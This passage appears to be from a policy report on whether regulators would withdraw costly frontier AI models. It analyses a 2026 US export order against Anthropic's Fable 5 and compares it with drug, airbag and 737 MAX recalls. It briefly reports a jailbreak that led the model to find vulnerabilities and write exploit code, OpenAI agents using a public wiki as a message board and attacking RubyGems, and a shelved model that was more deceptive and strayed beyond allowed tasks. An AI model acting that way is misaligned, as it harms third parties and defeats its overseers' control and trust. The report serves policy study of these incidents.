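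At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

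The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

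The government never formally ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans. Officials may not have expected a worldwide shutdown when they wrote the letter, but they let it continue for two weeks before making any exception.

### The government's reasons

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a broader reason, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

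David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or take the model down, and that Anthropic had refused. He described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable, and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

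The government has not published the evidence behind the order. In July, a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said the law did not require them to.

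### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, called the order disproportionate. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. Anthropic did not think this justified recalling a commercial model. It said that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no developer can yet make a model resist every jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in law.

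Anthropic later tested its claim, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

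If these tests are right, the order prevented very little of the harm described in the Amazon report, since an attacker could have used another model. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in this result. Officials could also have worried more about what a better jailbreak would unlock than about those particular flaws, because the model is so capable without its safeguards. That would be a reasonable ground for a short precautionary suspension, but a weak one for a long ban.

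Politics may also have played a part. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Two days after the export order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted that his department had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever", Fortune (2026) reported. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. But the administration also asked OpenAI, with which it had no such feud, to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI at first limited it to a small group of vetted partners.

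The order was all the more surprising because Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the government before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of new models and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. The government intervened ten days after this promise of restraint, the reverse of the flood-plain example, in which it promises to be tough and then gives in.

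### Whether access to a model is an export

The letter relied on two legal grounds, set out in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

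Neither ground seems to cover Anthropic's customers, who use the models remotely while the weights never leave Anthropic's control. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

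Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's possible reply that access amounts to a transfer of technology because of distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Under the export rules for ordinary software, showing source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but handing over object code, the version that a computer runs, does not, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to the source. If that possibility does not make sharing object code an export, according to the essay, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one.

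Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework "facially plausible". He thinks the weights clearly fall under export control, and that some dangerous answers might too, if they contain information needed to make or use a controlled item. A control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the fault, but not ordinary customers.

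In a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked the department for its evidence and the criteria it would use to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether anyone had invited Anthropic to fix the problem before the order.

Anthropic complied at once and negotiated. The legal challenge came from a customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, which sued in a Washington federal court on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the order a week later, leaving a judge little time to rule. A short suspension can work even if its legal basis is weak, because the developer comes under pressure immediately, while courts take time to rule. A weak legal basis would matter much more for a permanent withdrawal, since the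 developer would have time and a strong reason to fight it.

### What customers lost

Fable 5's wide deployment probably gave the government less reason to hesitate than its scale suggests, because the model had been out for only three days. Anthropic described it as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that many may have been able to use it, but very few can have rebuilt their work around it. Most could go back to Opus 4.8, which they had been using until that week.

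Switching to another model was not easy for every company. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that companies with Fable 5 built into their software could face interruptions, and that some might have to recheck customer commitments and data-handling rules before using another model. Products that automatically adopt the newest model were particularly exposed. TechSpot reported that Legion, which makes AI tools for lawyers, said each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive. Legion had to show serious harm to win its case, so it had reason to describe the danger in strong terms. But if its claim is accurate, a small company can come to depend on a new model within days.

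Customers also had little protection under their contracts. Spencer Fane points out that the 18-day suspension was longer than the outages for which suppliers usually give credits, but shorter than those that might let a customer end the contract. The firm advises companies to plan for a substitute and to make suppliers show that they have one. If many companies follow this advice, the next suspension will harm the public less and be easier for an authority to order.

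The order also harmed security. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to defenders so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers did, and the shutdown took it away from them. That may be why the government restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations first, even though it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5.

The order appears to have done little lasting damage to Anthropic itself. The whole suspension fell in the second quarter of 2026, and the company's revenue grew by almost half in the third, though nobody knows how much higher it would have been without the order. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, estimated the order's effect on Anthropic's value 90 days later. Its pessimistic estimate was about $627 billion under the ban and rose towards $720 billion after the government lifted it, while its median estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These figures, which come from one firm's model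 and not from market prices, suggest that the ban mainly made the bad outcomes worse.

### The terms on which the government lifted the order

Senior Anthropic executives, including co-founder Tom Brown, negotiated with Lutnick and other officials in Washington. Chief executive Dario Amodei, whom the administration had publicly attacked, stayed in the background. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and let its foreign employees use the model again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 the next day.

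In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) quotes Lutnick's letter as reserving the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter sets no criteria for reimposing the requirement and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, as Spencer Fane points out.

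Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. The company offered the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them and a large amount of computing power for joint research. Anthropic says government researchers who tested both the old and the new safeguards agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

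The fix made the model somewhat worse for honest users, because the new classifier wrongly flags more routine programming requests. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained that it also refused basic biology questions. Anthropic had therefore accepted a permanent change that inconvenienced its customers, in order to stop a behaviour that it considered nearly harmless. It made this concession within 18 days, which shows that it took the threat seriously, whether or not the reasons for the threat were sound.

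### How much the June case proves

Anthropic's latest valuation exceeded $900 billion, and it had confidentially filed to go public only weeks before. The government still acted within three days of the launch, and there is no sign on record that the model's training cost made officials hesitate. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the "too big to delete" view, that no government would dare interfere with a leading developer's best model.

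The more careful version of that view depends on what users would lose, and they stood to lose little from this order. The older models were still running, the weights were safe, and officials could end the suspension at any time. In the hypothetical tally of losses, a suspension with a previous version available caused by far the smallest loss of the six cases. Users would have lost far more if the order had covered every Claude model at once.

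The end of the case is harder to interpret. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban on a frontier model could shake confidence in the American AI industry. If he was right, that suggests officials can start a suspension much more easily than they can maintain one. But Anthropic also gave them a fix, so we don't know whether they would have kept the suspension in place if the model had a dangerous ability that a classifier could not contain.

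The case also changed what developers expect. The day after the order, the Cato Institute (2026) wrote that "no one saw this coming" and that the possibility of such an order had not been shaping AI companies' decisions. Kessler has since told Congress that companies know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary procedure. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warns investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

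Developers may not know how to avoid such an order. Anthropic had tested its safeguards with the government for weeks and still lost the model, while competitors whose models could apparently find the same flaws kept theirs. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach "volatile". A company that agrees might conclude that good relations with officials protect a model better than safeguards.

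### The EU's first months of enforcement

The European Commission has much clearer powers but has moved much more slowly. At the end of August 2026, a few weeks after those powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Some requests concerned safety and security, and others concerned copyright and transparency. Most went to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one.

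On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had been using a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission. Six days later researchers revealed that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

Asked about OpenAI's agents that day, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. He said the Commission could assess models, demand that developers reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

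The statement is weak evidence of the Commission's resolve, because the Commission gave up nothing and made no commitment by issuing it. Regnier described powers already in the statute and named no model. He would not say when OpenAI had filed its report. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks. If the report was late, the Commission had a fairly simple breach to pursue but did not say publicly that it would do so.

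The law also calls for patience at this stage. Its procedure is gradual by design, and the powers were less than six weeks old when Regnier spoke. The EU's cybersecurity agency already had access to Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. The Commission has announced no order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model since then. This could reflect reluctance to disrupt European users or an ordinary investigation, and only a failure to punish a serious breach would clearly point to reluctance.

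### The copyright suits

Private plaintiffs have asked for more from frontier developers than any regulator has. The most prominent demand came from the *New York Times*, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and asked the court to order their GPT models destroyed. In spring 2025 Judge Sidney Stein in New York let the main copyright claims go ahead. No judge has publicly granted the request, and a court would normally consider it only after finding that OpenAI had infringed the newspaper's copyright.

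GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model when the *Times* sued, but the company has long since replaced it, so destroying it now would do very little harm to OpenAI or its users. An order would hurt only if it also covered the current models, and the *Times* would have to link those models to its articles. A court that takes three years to decide will therefore usually have to choose between a nearly worthless model and one that millions of people have started using in the meantime.

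The largest settlement so far did not require the developer to delete or retrain any model. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued over books that the company had used to train Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the training itself was fair use, an exception in American copyright law, but that this did not excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library of pirated copies. That September the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, along with its copies of them.

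After Alsup's ruling, the authors had little legal basis for demanding Claude's destruction, because the unlawful copies were in the library. The settlement therefore doesn't show that they spared the model because it was too valuable. Anthropic had ample reason to settle even without a threat to Claude, because copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or $72 billion for 480,000 books. The *Times* case could still turn out differently, because the newspaper argues that the training was unlawful and that the models themselves contain copies of its articles.

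### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI gave up a frontier model without any public order to do so. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

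OpenAI made this decision even though it had already paid to train GPT-6.1 Astra. It was giving up future revenue, but no customers depended on the model yet. OpenAI also kept the weights, so it could still study the model or train it further. Fear of an order like the one in June may have contributed to the decision, but OpenAI gave its own test results as the reason.

The model had no revenue or customers before its launch. A year after release, the same faults would have been harder to act on, because OpenAI would have had revenue to protect and customers to move, and a regulator would have had to weigh their losses as well. A government can get a similar result with similarly little loss if it acts early enough, as the United States did when it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

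## Whether regulators withdraw costly drugs and products

The June 2026 order against Anthropic is a single case, but regulators have been removing other expensive products from sale for decades. Drugs are the most useful comparison because a new one can cost over a billion dollars to develop, more than any released AI model is known to have cost in its final training run. The record with drugs, cars and aircraft suggests that the money a company has spent makes little difference to regulators, who hesitate mostly when people would have no alternative.

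### What a new drug costs

Drug companies rarely publish what they spent on a particular drug, so researchers estimate it. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, worked out how much companies spent for each month that a patient took part in a trial, then applied this rate to 38 drugs approved in the United States in 2019. The median cost was $708 million and the mean was $1.31 billion. A few very expensive drugs account for much of the gap, and leaving out two of the 38 reduces the mean to $950 million.

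Most of the cost comes from drugs that failed. The median direct cost of a successful drug was $150 million. It rises to $193 million after adding the return that investors could have earned elsewhere, and to $708 million after adding a share of the spending on failures. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern, with a mean direct cost of $173 million that rises to $879 million after the same adjustments. *R&D Costs of New Medicines*, a review by Simoens and Huys (2021), found estimates from $944 million to $2.8 billion. Mulcahy and colleagues point out that one widely cited estimate of $2.8 billion relies on confidential company figures that outsiders cannot check. Drug companies have an interest in high estimates because they argue that lower prices would end expensive research.

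The gap between the direct and total cost of developing a drug is similar to the gap between the cost of a frontier model's final training run and its developer's whole research budget. By either measure, a regulator that withdraws a successful drug is removing a product that took about as much investment as a frontier model.

### Who can order a recall

| Product | US agency | What it can order |
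|---|---|---|
| Prescription drugs | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The end of a drug's approval, after notice and the chance of a hearing |
| Cars and car parts | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | A recall, after a formal finding of a defect that the manufacturer can contest |
| Aircraft | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | An immediate grounding |

The FDA cannot order a recall of most drugs. Representative Frank Pallone called this "unacceptable" at a congressional hearing, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, which campaigns against reliance on imports. The agency can ask a company to recall a drug, warn doctors, or go to court to seize the stock. The health secretary can also suspend an approval immediately if the drug is an imminent hazard, but the government has used this power only once, against the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977.

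Companies usually agree when the FDA asks them to withdraw a drug. Many cancer drugs reach the market through accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours. The company must then run a further trial to confirm that patients benefit. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that companies have appealed against a proposal to end such an approval only three times. The FDA's power to withdraw approval probably explains some of this cooperation. Companies also have little reason to fight for a drug that has just failed its trial, since doctors may stop prescribing it and insurers may stop covering it anyway.

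### Vioxx, Avastin and Makena

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004, without an order from any regulator. Sales of the drug had reached $2.5 billion the year before, and about two million people were taking it. A trial had just found that it roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events compared with a placebo. The difference appeared after 18 months of use. Merck's shares lost about $27 billion in value that day, and in 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits.

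Patients lost little when Merck withdrew Vioxx because they could switch to other painkillers. Merck also faced lawsuits that would have become much harder to defend if it had kept selling the drug. The FDA's record in the case is weaker. A trial published in 2000 had already found several times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart, and in 2002 the FDA settled for a label change. Even after the withdrawal, an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market, though Merck never brought it back.

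Avastin, a cancer drug made by Roche's subsidiary Genentech, is a clearer case of a regulator overruling a powerful company. The FDA gave it accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008. Later trials did not show that it helped patients live longer, and in December 2010 the agency proposed to withdraw the breast cancer approval. Genentech appealed, and some patients pleaded at a public hearing to keep the drug, which cost about $88,000 a year. The FDA's commissioner withdrew the approval in November 2011. But Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers, so doctors could still legally prescribe it for breast cancer. Roche also kept most of a business worth about $6 billion a year.

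The FDA took much longer over Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. It gave the drug accelerated approval in 2011, and sales were nearly $400 million in 2017. The confirmatory trial failed in March 2019. The FDA proposed withdrawal in October 2020 but did not hold a hearing until October 2022. Witten (2023) sent the commissioner her recommendations the following January in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, and the FDA (2023) ended the approval of Makena and eight generic copies on 6 April 2023. Covis, which then owned the drug, had offered to stop selling it but wanted time to use up its stock, and the FDA refused to allow that time.

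Makena had no approved substitute. In the FDA announcement, Commissioner Robert Califf called it "tragic" that researchers had not yet found an effective treatment. The agency could still withdraw the drug because patients lose nothing of medical value when they lose a drug that doesn't work. Makena and Avastin are less encouraging precedents for AI than they first appear, because a frontier model that a regulator wanted to remove would almost certainly be useful to most of its users, as Vioxx was.

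### How often the FDA ends accelerated approvals, and how quickly

Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, followed 167 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs, counting each use of a drug separately. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to full approval, 31 had been withdrawn, and 34 were still pending. The median time from approval to withdrawal was 3.8 years. It was also 3.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already under way at approval, but 7.3 years when the trial had not started.

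At most a third of the 31 withdrawals resemble the removal of a useful but dangerous AI model. In 12 cases the drug had shown no benefit, and in nine the company never produced the confirmatory evidence. The remaining ten involved concerns about safety, effectiveness or both. Many of the 31 withdrawals also ended just one use of a drug that the company went on selling for other uses.

Withdrawals are rarer outside cancer. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* covers 57 approvals between 1992 and 2018. One ended for lack of effectiveness after more than eleven years, and none ended for safety reasons. The FDA often added its most prominent safety warning to the label instead.

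Withdrawals seem to have become faster. Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, looked at all 278 accelerated approvals in those years, of which 32 had ended in withdrawal. The median time to withdrawal was 10.4 years for drugs approved in the first decade and 3.5 years for those approved in the last. All four researchers worked for Amgen, a large drug company, and they used the figures to argue against major changes to the programme. The comparison also exaggerates the improvement, because drugs approved after 2011 had been on the market for ten years at most when the study ended, so their slowest withdrawals had not happened yet.

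Use of a drug can fall substantially before the FDA withdraws it. *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* tracked patients with five cancers for which the FDA had approved drugs that were later withdrawn. These drugs accounted for 35.5 percent of new treatments before the publication of a failed trial, and 15.7 percent between publication and withdrawal. The formal order therefore disrupted far fewer people than an earlier one would have. But because the procedure is slow, thousands of patients may start a treatment after good evidence against it has appeared.

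### The 2022 reform

In December 2022, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which gave the FDA a faster procedure for ending accelerated approvals and let it require companies to have a confirmatory trial under way before approval. The FDA first used the procedure against Pepaxto, a treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024) puts the time from proposal to withdrawal at about seven months, compared with 11 for Avastin and 30 for Makena. The company, Oncopeptides, asked to keep the drug on the market for a narrower group of patients while it ran more studies, but the FDA refused.

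But Pepaxto was an easy test. An advisory committee had already voted 14 to 2 against the drug before the law passed, which Tobolowsky and Butler think saved time. Oncopeptides was a small company that had stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States in 2021, so the order cost it much less than losing a best-selling drug would have.

The number of withdrawals had also begun to rise before the reform. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawals of cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since, but they note that the FDA started reviewing doubtful approvals before Congress acted. The FDA may mainly have cleared a backlog, since the total has stopped growing. Tibau and colleagues counted 31 withdrawals in August 2024, and *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* gives the same number for August 2025. It also shows that 18 of the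 67 American cancer approvals still awaiting confirmation had trials past their deadline.

The expedited procedure doesn't apply to drugs with ordinary approval, such as Tavneos, which treats a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. Amgen acquired the drug by buying ChemoCentryx for $3.7 billion. Early in 2026 the FDA asked Amgen to withdraw it, and Amgen refused. According to MedCity News (2026), the agency then warned of serious liver injuries, some fatal. In April the FDA (2026) formally proposed to end the approval, and Amgen asked for a hearing. Amgen (2026) calls Tavneos "one of very few treatment options" for people with severe disease, and it sent the FDA new analyses in July. GDN Online reported that the drug stays on sale in the United States until Amgen withdraws it or the FDA commissioner orders its removal.

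The European Union moved faster and revoked its authorisation in early August. European regulators had found "serious breaches" of protocol in the main trial (Kansteiner, 2026, *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*). Both authorities were reviewing the same drug, with the same development cost and much the same evidence, so the difference in timing probably owes more to their procedures than to the price Amgen paid.

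The FDA can also act too abruptly. In July 2025, after several patients had died of liver failure, it demanded that Sarepta stop shipping Elevidys, a $3.2 million gene therapy for a fatal muscle disease. Parents campaigned to get it back, and within two weeks the agency allowed shipments for children who could still walk. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that the FDA had skipped its usual withdrawal process, which would have given families and doctors time to comment and prepare. As with the order against Claude Fable 5, officials started the suspension easily and soon relaxed it. Anthropic had supplied a technical fix before officials relaxed that order, but Elevidys had not changed.

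### Exemptions for drugs in short supply

The clearest evidence that regulators spare products people depend on comes from cheap generic drugs. The FDA can ban a foreign factory's products from the United States when inspectors find serious violations there. ProPublica found that since 2013 the agency had exempted at least 150 drugs or ingredients, made at more than 20 factories, from such bans because it feared shortages. These exemptions are a form of forbearance, which means an authority chooses not to use a power it has against a known breach.

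In 2022, for example, inspectors visited a factory in Halol, India, that belonged to Sun Pharma, a company with nearly $2 billion in annual American sales. They found what looked like metal shavings on equipment and water leaking near areas where workers made sterile drugs. The FDA banned the factory's products but let it keep shipping more than a dozen of them. The next year, the agency banned two factories owned by another Indian company, Intas, while granting them more than 50 exemptions. Inspectors had described a "cascade of failure" and the destruction of test records at those factories.

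Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre for most of this period, defended the exemptions as "a practical approach". She told ProPublica that without them the agency might have had to buy from a completely unknown manufacturer. The FDA required extra quality checks, sometimes by an independent laboratory, and ended exemptions once a shortage was no longer likely. But it didn't routinely test the drugs itself, and until 2024 it didn't mention the exemptions in its annual reports to Congress on shortages. About 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths appear in complaints about exempted drugs from three of the factories, although nobody has established that the drugs caused them. The Senate Special Committee on Aging gives a more definite example, a blood pressure drug found in 2021 to contain a probable carcinogen from an exempted factory in China.

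ProPublica reported, under the heading "Too Big to Fail", that the FDA had approved hundreds of generic drugs from companies with poor inspection records until it could no longer do without them. "They grew to be monsters and now we can't go back," said Peter Baker, a former FDA inspector. When inspectors returned to Halol in June 2025, they found much the same problems, and the agency kept both the ban and the exemptions.

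Regulators spared cheap generic drugs that hospitals could not replace, and were stricter with Vioxx and Avastin. Those two drugs cost far more to develop than a generic, whose manufacturer copies an existing medicine. If regulators had been reluctant to waste development spending, they would have done the opposite. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the spared drugs may therefore be an inexpensive model that hospitals have built into their records systems, rather than the costliest model on the market.

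The exemptions also let the FDA punish a company without cutting off its customers. Sun was still penalized for its violations, because it lost the right to export everything else that the factory made. An AI regulator could similarly withdraw a model from the general public but let hospitals keep using it under supervision. The regulator would have to monitor those exemptions more closely than the FDA did, or they could become permanent.

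### The Takata recall

Car regulators faced a shortage of replacements when airbags made by the Japanese company Takata began to explode. The chemical that inflated the airbags broke down in heat and humidity, so they could spray metal fragments at the driver when they went off. Honda began a small recall in 2008. In November 2014 NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, demanded a national recall of driver-side airbags. Takata refused, arguing that the evidence supported a recall only in humid regions. It reversed its position in May 2015 and declared the airbags in about 34 million vehicles defective. The American recall, the largest in the country's history, eventually covered about 67 million airbags.

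Nobody could make that many replacements quickly. NHTSA therefore spread the recall over several years in order of risk, starting with older cars in hot, humid states. Most owners kept driving in the meantime, because losing the car would have been a serious hardship and a working airbag still protected them in most crashes. The agency told owners of the most dangerous cars, some Hondas and Acuras from 2001 to 2003 whose airbags had up to a 50 percent chance of rupturing in a crash, to drive only to a dealer for repair. The airbags have killed at least 28 people in the United States, some of them in cars that had already been recalled.

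Takata agreed in 2017 to pay $1 billion in a criminal case and filed for bankruptcy that June. The prospect of ruining the company did not stop the recall. Rival suppliers made many of the replacement parts, and the supply of parts limited how fast NHTSA could act. If competitors could not take on all of an AI model's users at once, a regulator could likewise begin with the most dangerous uses.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

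The aircraft case is less flattering to American regulators. A 737 MAX, Boeing's newest passenger jet, crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and killed 189 people. Faulty sensor data had caused the plane's software to push its nose down repeatedly. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

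A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and the European Union followed on 12 March. The FAA said that evening that it saw no basis for a grounding, then ordered one on 13 March, a few hours after Canada. The FAA explained that new satellite data and evidence from the crash site had linked the two accidents. This may well be true, since Canada also cited the satellite data. But China and the EU acted without waiting for that link, and both had less reason to worry about Boeing's workers and suppliers.

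The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Airlines coped better because the MAX was still new. Southwest, its largest operator, had 34 in a fleet of about 750. The FAA let the plane return in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software and pilots had new training requirements.

Foreign regulators may find it easier to act against an American AI model for the same reason. Their own citizens would lose some services, but most of the lost profit and jobs would be in the United States. In the June 2026 order, however, the American government acted first against an American company. A foreign order can also put pressure on the home regulator, because once other countries have grounded a plane or banned a model, the home regulator may later have to defend leaving it in service.

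### What a recall costs shareholders

A recall may deter companies more than its direct cost alone would. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, compared the share prices of drug and car companies around recalls with the prices predicted from the wider market. They estimated that the companies lost about twelve times the direct cost of the recall, such as repairing or destroying the products, and attributed part of this loss to damaged reputation. Competitors' shares also fell, which suggests that rivals have less reason to welcome a recall than one might expect.

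Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* and challenged the result. After correcting problems in the sample, they found little evidence that recalls had significantly reduced the value of the car companies. They did not re-examine the drug recalls. The two industries could plausibly differ, because most car recalls end with a free repair, whereas a drug company may lose the product.

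Even a large fall in a company's share price doesn't measure the effect of a recall alone, because investors learn about the defect at the same time and start to expect lawsuits. Merck's market value fell in one day by about eleven times Vioxx's annual sales, but much of that loss would have followed the trial results even if the drug had stayed on the market. If the same is true of AI, a developer would have reason to fear the discovery of a serious fault whether or not it believed a regulator would remove the model.

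### What carries over to AI models

Of the lessons from these cases, the importance of substitutes applies best to frontier models. Merck's customers had other painkillers and airlines had other planes, but hospitals often had no other source for an exempted generic. Most users of a single frontier model are closer to Merck's customers, as long as the order leaves competing models and the developer's earlier versions available.

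The victims of an AI model are likely to differ from those of a drug. People who took Vioxx bore its risks themselves, so they had a reason to stop once they knew the risks, and those who had heart attacks could sue. If someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the victims may never have used the model, and its other users have no personal reason to give it up. Regulators therefore cannot count on demand falling before they act, as it did for the cancer drugs. Investigators may also struggle to show which model the attacker used. Without identifiable victims, officials would come under much less pressure than the FAA did after two crashes.

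The burden of proof also differs between drugs and frontier models. A company with an accelerated approval has to confirm that its drug works, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the company fails to do so. No general rule of this kind applies to frontier models, so the authority usually has to find the evidence of danger itself. Even if AI developers also needed approval before selling a model, the evidence would be harder to produce. The Vioxx trial compared patients on the drug with similar patients on a placebo, but researchers cannot easily compare a world that has a particular AI model with one that doesn't.

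Delay would also weaken an AI regulator's withdrawal order. A successful drug can earn money under patent for ten years or more, so a withdrawal after four years still costs its maker a great deal. A flagship AI model usually has a successor in about a year. If a regulator took as long as the FDA did over Pepaxto, the FDA's fastest contested case, more than half of that year would pass before the order. If it took as long as the FDA did over Makena, few people would still be using the model when the order came.

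But a regulator can more easily make a temporary order against an AI model, because the developer can often change the model. Merck had to withdraw Vioxx because it could not alter what the drug did to the heart, whereas Boeing could rewrite its software and Anthropic could add a classifier. A temporary order is no easier to make if the developer cannot repair the fault.

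## Whether governments let large banks and firms fail

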